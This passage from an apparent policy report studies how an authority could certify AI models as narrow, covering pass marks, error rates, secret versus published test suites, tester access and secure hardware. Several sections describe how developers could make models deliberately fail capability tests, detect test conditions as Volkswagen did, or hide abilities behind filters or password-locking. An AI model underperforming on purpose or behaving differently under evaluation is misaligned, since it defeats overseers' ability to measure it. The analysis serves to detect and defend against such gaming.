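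A false pass permits one training run, and the danger from that run depends on its size and on who can get the model. This is a reason to set a finite ratio, although people who think that general AI could cause human extinction may say that the ratio has no limit. If it had none, the authority should refuse everyone, and there would be no exemption. Anterola and colleagues include access in their model of harm from misuse. They set the harm at 1 for an AI model available through a public online service, lower for more restricted access, and higher for published parameters. An authority could similarly use a stricter threshold for models whose developers intend to publish them.

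False fails do harm beyond the lost models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. If most refusals are mistaken, developers will stop treating a refusal as information about their model, and some may look for ways around the authority. Still, the authority can reverse a false fail by testing again, whereas it can't recall parameters published after a false pass.

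### Twenty vetoes

If failing any one test disqualifies a model, each added test raises the chance of wrongly refusing a narrow model. If a narrow model takes 20 independent tests and has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, its chance of passing them all is 0.95^20, or 36%. The other 64% of narrow models would be refused, or about 629 of the 980 narrow applicants in the example.

False passes do not accumulate in this way, because a general model must pass every test to be wrongly exempted. The authority can therefore set each threshold so that fewer narrow models fail. To keep the overall rate of false fails at 5%, it can let each test wrongly fail only about 0.26% of narrow models. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar calculation for US rocket launches, where regulators replaced a risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards with a single limit of 100 in a million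 for all three together.

The drawback is that each test becomes less sensitive. This hardly matters for a model with ability in many fields, because it has many chances to fail. It matters much more for a chemistry model with one hidden skill, such as programming, because only one of the 20 tests could reveal that skill.

The authority could instead refuse a model only if it fails three or more of the 20 tests, which brings false fails down to 7.5%. But a developer could then deliberately add ability in two outside fields and still qualify. It might be better to refuse any model that fails in one of the few fields where ability would be most dangerous, such as programming and AI research, and to limit the number of failures allowed across the others.

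All these figures assume that the tests are independent. If the 20 tests share an encoding or a harness, a narrow model that fails one by mistake is likely to fail others too, and the overall rate of false fails will be lower than 64%. In the extreme case, where the same models fail every test, the rate stays at 5%. The authority can measure the overall rate for its own tests by running them on models it knows to be narrow.

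### Adding a margin for the elicitation gap

Testers usually underestimate a model, so the pass mark has to be lower than the ability level that would worry the authority. Raman and colleagues suggest setting it well below human expert level, for example halfway, particularly for models with published parameters. They also argue that some thresholds should give no credit for safeguards, because users can bypass or remove nearly all of them.

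Dividing the worrying score by the typical gain from better elicitation is an unreliable way to set a pass mark, because scores near the bottom of the scale do not grow by a steady factor. If success on 10% of programming tasks would be worrying and better elicitation typically triples a score, this method gives a pass mark of 3.3%. But GPT-4 Turbo's score on software flaws rose fourteenfold with a better harness, and multiplying a score of zero by any factor predicts no improvement.

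A margin in difficulty avoids this problem. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* advises testing at the critical level and within some margin of it. If the authority is worried about hour-long programming tasks, it can require the model to fail ten-minute ones. On METR's curve, the chance of success depends on the ratio between the model's time horizon and the length of the task, so better elicitation would have to lengthen the horizon sixfold before the model did as well on hour-long tasks as it had on ten-minute ones.

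Even this may not be enough. When AISI allowed current frontier agents more tokens, their 80% horizon grew sevenfold. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, so a margin that looks generous in minutes may be small in difficulty. The testers should run a few general models of known ability on the easier tasks to check that they do better on these than on the critical tasks.

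Too large a margin would make any sign of ability outside the model's domain a reason to refuse the exemption. Raman and colleagues oppose thresholds so low that they cover anything testers can detect, because developers would then have a reason to use insensitive tests. They would instead investigate small effects further. Evo 2's modest success on bit-string puzzles, for example, warrants more tests rather than an automatic refusal.

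### Borderline models

Some models will score so close to the threshold that chance decides whether they pass. Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries commonly handle this by setting two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one needs no further measures. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

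The authority could certify a model outright if the upper bound on its ability outside its narrow domain is below the lower limit, and refuse it if the evidence puts that ability above the upper limit. A model in between could get a conditional certificate, which might forbid publication and further training, confine the model to one secure facility, and set an expiry date. The authority could also require the developer to remove unrelated text from the training data before training the next version, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

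Eide and Holt use conditions for a different kind of doubt. If independent graders cannot agree on how well a robot performs in some respect, Eide and Holt remove that item from the certificate and impose operating controls instead, such as human oversight or a restricted environment. This is sensible for a robot in a hospital but would be risky for a training exemption, because such controls limit how people use a model without making the model narrower. An applicant could then benefit from results that graders found hard to interpret.

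A conditional status also needs a deadline, because a postponed threshold may never be set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer's policy that lists capabilities which may need stronger safeguards but postpones any threshold until the developer has investigated them. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic deferred its threshold for cyberattacks in one version of its policy and dropped the category in a later one.

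Retests can settle a borderline case, but they may have to be large. If a model's true success rate is 2% and the limit is 3%, even a retest of roughly 800 tasks has only about an even chance of showing that the model is below the limit.

Unlimited retests would also undermine the pass mark. A general model with a 10% chance of wrongly passing one test has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The authority should therefore combine the results of all attempts, including every failure. It also cannot add tasks until the result looks good and then apply the rule of three, which assumes that the tester fixed the number of tasks beforehand. Other methods give bounds that hold no matter when the tester stops. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives such a bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that has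 not yet appeared in testing.

Every refused applicant should be able to appeal, because many refusals are likely to be mistaken. Suppose all 67 refused models in the example take a second, independent test with the same error rates, and the authority certifies those that pass. About 47 of the 49 narrow models would be certified, but so would about 2 of the 18 general ones, doubling the number of false passes. A more thorough second test that catches 99% of general models would reduce the expected number of extra false passes to 0.2.

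These figures are optimistic, because a narrow model that failed for a systematic reason will probably fail again. The applicant should therefore be able to appeal against the test itself, but not the pass mark. The applicant could show, for example, that the tasks were faulty or that the authority had counted pharmacology as a separate field from chemistry.

### Computation as a first filter

An authority can't run all these tests on every model. Koessler and colleagues would first use training computation to pick out models that need scrutiny, then use capabilities to decide what happens to them. They would not base the final decision on computation because it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Raman and colleagues recommend a similar order within the tests themselves, with quick benchmarks first, then expert testing for models whose scores raise concern.

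The best argument for starting with computation is that the authority can count it before training begins, whereas a capability test needs at least a partly trained model. Scher and colleagues want developers to stop before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards the authority would have to control everyone who runs it. A count of FLOP is also harder to dispute than a test result. Finke observes that conditions for relaxing a treaty generally trade accuracy against verifiability, and that applies here because FLOP are easier to verify but tests are a more accurate guide to what a model can do.

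The argument against filtering by compute first is that later tests cannot correct the filter's mistakes. Suppose 30% of the general models that should worry the authority fall below the compute line. If the tests catch 90% of the rest, the procedure catches only 63% of all the models that should worry the authority. Developers would also have a reason to stay just under the line and improve their models in other ways, such as training a small model to imitate a large one.

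Scher and colleagues call their limits best guesses and chose them conservatively because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. If training methods kept improving at the historical rate, the authority would also have to lower the limits by two thirds each year to keep catching equally capable models. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be morally undesirable.

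Computation is still the more practical place to start, provided that the authority sets the threshold low and does not treat a small training run as proof that a model is narrow. It could set a lower threshold for models trained on general text than for models trained only on protein or weather data. It could also test a random sample of the models below the threshold each year. If some of them turned out to be general, the authority would know that the threshold was too high.

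## Published and confidential test suites

Once the authority has set a pass mark, it has to decide who may see the tests. If it publishes them, a developer can build a suitable adapter, try the tests before applying, point out faulty tasks and ask another laboratory to repeat the result. Developers who might lose a year's work to a refusal can fairly ask for publication. But a developer who knows the tests can also train a general model to fail them, so that it would qualify as narrow while keeping its other abilities.

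Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions have got into a model's training data. This normally raises scores, because the model can repeat answers it has already seen. An applicant for a narrow exemption wants low scores outside its field, so it would use a leaked test to lower them. Lowering scores takes less information than raising them, because the applicant doesn't need to know the right answers.

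| What the developer knows | How it could raise a score | How it could lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Train the model to repeat the answers | Train the model to get these questions wrong |
| Questions only | Work out the answers first, then do the same | Train the model to get these questions wrong |
| Subjects only | Teach the subject, which gives the model a real ability | Train the model to fail or refuse the whole subject |
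| Format only | Practise on similar tasks | Train the model to fail anything that looks like a test |

A filter can greatly lower a model's test score without changing the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with a filter that blocked questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI recorded a score of 93.18% when an older Anthropic model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when it counted them as failures. Anthropic built the filter for safety, but a developer seeking an exemption could build one to block the questions in a published list of tests.

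A tester who has the model's parameters can run it without the filter. A model trained to fail is harder to restore, although Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden abilities of their password-locked models by fine-tuning them on good demonstrations. Publishing a test is therefore riskiest when testers only question the finished model, and less risky when they fine-tune it first.

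### Leaked and faulty questions in existing benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems, each describing a fault in a real open-source program that the model has to repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model over 15 turns to find out what it remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original repair for one problem from the problem's identification number alone.

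A model that remembers those 500 problems would be a bad positive control. It would score well, and the testers would conclude that their tasks can detect programming ability, when the tasks might only detect familiarity with the problems.

OpenAI's audit also found faulty marking. It covered 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had serious faults. Some of the automatic checks rejected correct repairs because they required a function name that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI has its own coding models to promote, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also uses the label "Flawed". Developers have every reason to complain about such faults on an ordinary leaderboard, but in a test of narrowness the same faults would help a general model pass. Its developer would keep quiet about them, so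 an authority can't rely on applicants to point out the errors that cause false passes.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how much familiarity with a test raises a model's score. They wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. People could barely tell the two sets apart. When asked to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Some language models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic as well as memorizing some answers.

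An authority could detect suppression by checking whether a model does better on new tasks than on a matched set of published ones. Suppose a model solves none of 300 published programming tasks but 8 of 300 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, the chance of all eight successes falling among the new tasks would be less than 1 in 250. But this comparison only catches a developer who suppressed the model's performance on particular tasks. A model trained to fail at all programming would fail both sets equally, so the authority also needs to test some unannounced subjects.

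ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles and games public and divides the rest into two hidden sets. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, after their providers agree not to retain the tasks. ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tasks on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days. It accepts that some semi-private tasks may still leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private set. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public, 120 semi-private and 120 fully private evaluation puzzles, and competitors' programs attempt the fully private ones offline, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026).

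High scores on the public tasks mean very little. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results by AI agents on the same games but claims only that the public set is saturated. The researchers removed the names of the benchmark and the games but could not rule out that a model recognised a game from how it looked and responded to moves.

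Chollet and colleagues argue that developers can now overfit even to hidden puzzles that never leak, if those puzzles are too similar to the public ones. Suppression would probably carry over in the same way, so a model trained to fail a thousand published puzzles might fail the hidden ones too. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are deliberately different from its public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for.

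The drawback is that a gap between public and hidden scores becomes hard to interpret. For ARC-AGI-2, whose sets are almost equally difficult, ARC Prize accepts outside submissions only if the two scores are within 3 percentage points. For ARC-AGI-3, it allows 15 points. *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. To detect suppression, an authority would have to measure the relative difficulty of its sets on models known to be honest. It should also compare the number of successes on each set instead of using a fixed limit on the gap, because a model that scored 0% on public tasks and 2.5% on hidden ones would be within the ARC-AGI-2 limit.

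### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong when only some parties can see a test. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of them had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

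In the discussion thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath material. The thread does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

Withholding the 50 solutions makes sense for an ordinary benchmark, because a developer then can't simply train its model on the answers. For a test of narrowness, the authority would have to withhold the questions too, because a developer could use them alone to train its model to fail.

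Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Only 12 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark are public. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI then addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, so some of the errors probably lasted a year and a half.

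### Volkswagen and the known test cycle

The closest precedent for suppression comes from car emissions testing, where a product also passes by producing a low reading. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate that it meets federal emission standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service reports that Volkswagen installed software in nearly half a million diesel cars to detect when they were undergoing the official test.

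Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

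DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators found the software after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, questioned the cars' emissions in 2014. The software had left the emission controls weakened while the researchers measured the cars in ordinary driving, because that driving did not match the laboratory routine. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports that the EPA told manufacturers in September 2015 that it would add tests designed to look for such devices. Manufacturers could no longer assume that they knew all the conditions under which the agency would measure a car.

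An AI authority could adapt the road test to models that accept text by writing tasks that look like ordinary customers' requests and sending them through the service that customers use. If the model writes working programs in response to these requests but fails every programming task in the official test, its developer would need to explain the difference.

Models that don't use language are harder to catch in this way. A contract written in nucleotides doesn't resemble any genome, so a developer could train a DNA model to produce nonsense whenever its input is not plausible DNA. The tester can't disguise the contract, and a DNA model without this training would probably produce nonsense too. Testers therefore have to fine-tune the model, which can bring out an ability that it doesn't show when it receives a foreign input.

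### Designs between open and secret

The authority can publish its method and keep the tasks secret. Applicants would know the scoring rules, the adaptation budget, the pass mark and the format, and would get enough sample tasks to build an adapter. The authority could also announce 16 of its 20 outside fields and keep four secret. A developer who suppressed a model's abilities in the 16 announced fields would still risk being caught by the tests in the other four. The secret fields should be far from the model's declared field, to avoid disputes about neighbouring subjects.

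Drawing test tasks at random from a large pool limits the harm from a partial leak. Suppose the authority draws 300 tasks from a pool of 10,000, and a general model could solve half of the pool, but its developer has obtained some of the tasks and trained the model to fail them. To have even a 5% chance of failing all 300, the model would have to fail about 98% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. But if the whole pool is public, the developer can train on all 10,000, and the random draw only prevents testers from choosing tasks that favor or disadvantage an applicant.

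Another option is to generate new tasks each time. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a short program writes a new mathematics problem for every test and never uses it again. They object that such programs mostly change the numbers in the same few problems. A developer could also run a published program many times and train a model to fail the resulting problems.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) hides the rules as well as the individual puzzles. Its creators run each competitor's code on their own machines, so competitors never receive the puzzles. For one set, they started with 98 candidate rules and kept 50. To check that the rules were new, they tried each rule's solution on 1,920 public puzzles and dropped six rules whose solutions matched some of them. ARC-AGI-3 checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined.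 If so, the games were probably too similar. An authority could use either check to make sure its hidden tasks are not variants of published ones.

Tasks can also be made public after use. Zhang and colleagues promised to release their problems once three open models of different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. They kept a small reserve of unused problems in case the main set leaked. Releasing tasks after use lets a refused applicant examine the tasks it was judged on and other people look for faults that helped a general model pass. If they find any, the authority should be able to reopen the affected certificates. Developers will train on the released tasks, so each new set must differ from the last in more than wording.

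Before the release, applicants need some assurance that nobody changed the tasks after seeing their model. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file, can provide it. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using hashes to show that the model under test is the one its developer trained or deployed.

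An authority could publish a hash of each test task before applications open. When it later releases the tasks, anyone can recompute the hashes and compare them with the published ones. The authority should add a long random string to each task before hashing it, or a developer could guess short questions and check the guesses against the hashes. Hashing each task separately also lets the authority reveal one task during an appeal and keep the rest secret. A matching hash shows that the authority fixed the task in advance, but not that the task is fair.

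### A suite written by two rival states

States that share a moratorium will want to check the models their rivals exempt. If State B has built a protein model, State A won't trust a secret test that B wrote. B could have given the questions to the model's developer, or filled the test with faulty tasks that every model fails. B also has reason to distrust a test from A, because A could use unfair tasks to block a useful model or ask questions designed to extract secrets from it.

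Scher and Thiergart set three requirements for testing between states: the testers must have the right model, both the model and the test questions must stay secret, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. They suggest running the test on secure hardware with code that both sides have approved, but B would normally have to read the questions to approve them. They also suggest a jointly built "evaluations bot", an AI system that both sides trust to carry out the tests. This bot would probably have to be a general model itself.

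A simpler solution is for each state to write half of the suite. The design below is a proposal, since no such suite seems to exist.

The halves have to be larger than they first appear. With 300 tasks in each of 20 outside fields, all failed, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate in each field is about 1%. If A writes half of them, it contributes 150 per field. A has to assume that B's developer has seen the other 150, so it can rely only on its own, which give a bound of about 2%. To get 1%, A would have to write 300 per field itself. B's half does the same job when A's developers apply. The test could run as follows, with 150 tasks per field from each state:

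1. The states agree on the declared field, the scoring rules, the pass mark and the acceptable grounds for challenging a task. They publish all of these.
2. Each state writes its 3,000 tasks and a reserve, and publishes their hashes.
3. Each state commits to a secret random number by publishing its hash, then reveals the number. The two numbers together select 60 tasks from each half, which both states inspect and then replace from the reserve. If none of the 60 is faulty, the fault rate in that half is probably below 5%. If too many are faulty, the author has to revise the whole half.
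4. General models supplied by both states take the tests as positive controls, alongside untrained copies of the candidate. The testers replace tasks that no control can solve and tasks that the untrained copies solve.
5. The candidate takes both halves. If it solves several of A's tasks but none of B's, and the controls found the halves equally difficult, A has reason to suspect that the developer knew B's questions.

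B has no reason to challenge a task that its model failed, so disputes will concern only the tasks the model solved. A would reveal those tasks, and B could check them against the hashes. B might argue that a task belongs to the declared field, that a model could guess the answer, or that the answer A marked as correct is wrong. A panel with equal numbers of members from each state and a neutral chair could decide these disputes.

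The rules also need to cover a panel that fails to agree. If the disputed task were dropped, B could erase every success by refusing to compromise. Replacing it with one new task would be nearly as bad, because a model with a 2% success rate would almost certainly fail it. A should instead test the model on 150 new tasks in the same field. A model with a 2% success rate would solve at least one of them about 95% of the time, while a model that really is narrow would have a fair chance of being cleared.

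Inspecting 60 random tasks gives B some protection against questions designed to extract secrets. A single such question among 3,000 would have only a 2% chance of being inspected, but if A included 50 of them, B would have a nearly two-in-three chance of finding at least one. B could reduce the risk further by insisting that A learn only whether each answer was right, without seeing the answer itself.

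## What access testers need

A tester who can only send tasks to a model and read its answers cannot fine-tune it, attach a trained adapter inside it, or compare it with an untrained copy. Most of the evidence for a certificate comes from those experiments, so the access a developer grants limits what the test can prove.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what an auditor can see and do. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access adds context, including training data, code and documentation. The paper also describes "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor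 can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

The table applies Casper and colleagues' scheme, which they did not write about exemptions, to the three claims behind a certificate. The ratings depend on which experiments each level of access allows.

| Access | Confinement to the field | Hard to broaden | No agency outside the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Can disprove it, but gives weak support | No support | Some support, if testers can use their own harness |
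| Queries with output probabilities | Somewhat better support | No support | The same |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Fair support | Fair support, if testers can also train untrained copies | Fair support |
| Full weights | Good support, within the adaptation budget | Good support, within the same budget | Good support, for the harnesses testers can build |
| Weights, training data, code and staff interviews | Best support | Best support | Best support |

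### Queries and probabilities

Query access can be fairly extensive. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) got access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, all through an online interface. The scores of Claude Fable 5 showed that testing without filters matters for an exemption too. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report.

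Output probabilities can show that a model has learned something about a task even when its answers are no better than guessing. Suppose a tester encodes four possible answers as the nucleotides A, C, G and T, and a DNA model always ranks A highest. The model scores 25%, the same as guessing. But if it gives C a probability of 30% when C is correct and 15% when it isn't, it has learned something about the task.

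Probabilities also help a tester train an adapter in front of the model, though very slowly. Training needs the gradient, which shows how to change each adjustable number to improve the result. A tester who has the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Without them, the simplest method is to change one number at a time and query the model again, so an adapter with 100,000 adjustable numbers needs about 100,000 queries for each training step. Quicker estimates exist but are noisier. For this reason, Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

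### Why queries cannot settle whether a model is easy to broaden

Querying a model tests it with its current weights, but the claim about broadening concerns what it would do after someone changed them. For instance, models that had never seen certain biology and models trained to suppress it would both answer questions about it poorly, but O'Brien and colleagues found that only the second kind recovered quickly with fine-tuning.

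More queries would not solve this. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Here even an infinite number would fail, because the model's answers do not depend on how its weights would change. Queries can only refute the claim, for instance by showing that a supposed protein model can learn to sort contracts when given examples in its input.

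*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for testing through queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that this access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. These are good reasons to use queries for a system certificate, but a model certificate requires more than queries.

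### Fine-tuning interfaces and full weights

An interface that lets customers fine-tune a model without downloading it gives testers their first direct evidence about broadening. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 as an early example. But services designed for customers usually offer few settings, and testers need to vary the learning rate, freeze chosen layers and add new layers for inputs the model was not built to take. Above all, they need to give untrained copies of the model the same training.

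With full weights, testers can run all of these experiments and also probe the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues argue that a failed probe can be stronger evidence than a wrong answer, because a model is unlikely to act on information that no classifier can recover from its internal activity. They accept that such methods are imperfect, and nobody has yet fully analyzed how a large network works.

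Testers can't tell from the weights alone how a model was developed. With the training data, they can look for general text. If general text made up 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset, that would be a billion tokens, enough to justify more tests of language ability. The developer's code and settings also help, because finding good fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, as Casper and colleagues note. Testers can also interview staff to ask whether anyone trained the model to fail outside its field.

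An authority should therefore require at least flexible fine-tuning with untrained controls before it issues a model certificate. For models that do not use language, it should require the full weights, because the adapters and probes depend on them.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI companies. Each higher level gives the auditor more access and rules out more ways the auditor could be wrong.

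| Level | Main access | What an audit could still miss | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, output probabilities, filters switched off | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
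| AAL-3 | Full access to all models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception or compromised chips | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed large investments soon. AAL-1, the only level that was ready, can miss the hidden abilities that matter most for an exemption.

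These levels are for grading companies, whereas an exemption covers one model. A tester of a protein model might need the model access that AAL-3 provides, but not years of monitoring the developer. A university laboratory with one model and a few dozen chips has much less to hide and fewer places to hide it than a company with hundreds of versions. Rival states are a harder case. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 to provide "treaty-grade" confirmation even against an opponent with plenty of money and a strong motive to cheat.

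They also recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This approach suits an exemption well because a developer who will not allow fine-tuning has not supported the claim that the model is hard to broaden, and the authority can withhold the certificate.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes their access as "comparable to an employee's". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Within days, more than 100 people signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company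 and disclose what access they had.

AI companies have set varying terms for outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes people who said that by early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over full reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings. Its other evaluators have less access so far, and those in its lowest tier need approval to publish.

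OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. One of them, the research group Transluce, will have six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for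 embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

None of these evaluators is checking whether a model is narrow. Anthropic does not give even METR access to its model architecture, which would be a serious problem for such a check because a tester who does not know the architecture cannot build an untrained copy of the model. The developer would have to build and train the copy, even though it has an interest in how well the copy does.

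The programmes are also voluntary, and the companies choose their own evaluators. An authority that grants exemptions would have more power because applicants need its approval. It could choose the testers and set their access as a condition of applying.

### Protecting weights, trade secrets and patient data

Developers have good reasons to resist deep access. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole model, and testers who visit several companies could carry methods from one to another. Even an interface that never releases the weights may leak them. Most of a network's parameters are in layers that multiply their input by a table of weights. If such a layer takes in 4,000 numbers, a tester can calculate every weight in the table by recording 4,000 suitably varied inputs and their outputs. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for developers to contest particular requests.

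Testing on the developer's premises reduces the risk of leaks because testers work on the developer's machines and take away only agreed results. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They add that staff who move to a competitor may leak more than auditors do. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

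Some protections for the developer would damage the test. AI companies and evaluators have discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, according to The Indian Express. In a test for an exemption, those staff would see the secret tasks. Brundage and colleagues recommend environments that prevent the company from observing the tests and the auditor from taking anything out. The other measure under discussion, a ban on evaluators working at two companies at once, would not damage the test, but it would further limit the availability of testers, who are already scarce.

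Another objection to giving testers access is that a medical model's training data may include patient records that the developer has no right to show anyone. The tester might not need to read them. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submit the tests to be run on the real ones. A tester could write a program that sorts documents by subject, try it on invented records, and receive only the number of real documents on each subject. A model can also memorise parts of its training data, so the weights need similar care, and testers should delete their fine-tuned copies when they finish.

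The untrained copy could serve as the mock model because it has the candidate's design but nothing learned from patient data or years of expensive training.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Secure hardware could let two parties run a test when neither wants to show the other its files. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and can sign a record of the code it ran. A test would work like this:

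1. The developer and the authority approve the test program and record its hash.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the authority loads the encrypted tasks.
3. The hardware confirms that it is running the approved program, then decrypts both inside the protected area.
4. Only the score and a signed record leave.

Testers learn very little about the model from a score. A score with four decimal digits contains about 13 bits of information, so 1,000 runs release about 13,000 bits. The weights of a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 160 billion bits.

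Elicitation fits this arrangement less well, because testers keep changing their programs as they learn what works, and the developer would have to approve every change. The two sides could instead approve one flexible training program in advance, and the testers could then choose the data and settings. The testers would still see less than they would on the developer's premises. For instance, a model might fail because a task was badly formatted, and the testers couldn't tell that from the score alone.

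The technology is also immature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected evaluations on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. If State B owns the machine, it can take the chip apart, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights, runs the test, and produces a proof that the committed model gave the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, though it wouldn't show whether the tasks were good. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, which has limited the method to models much smaller than the largest. Proving a whole fine-tuning run would take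 even more computation.

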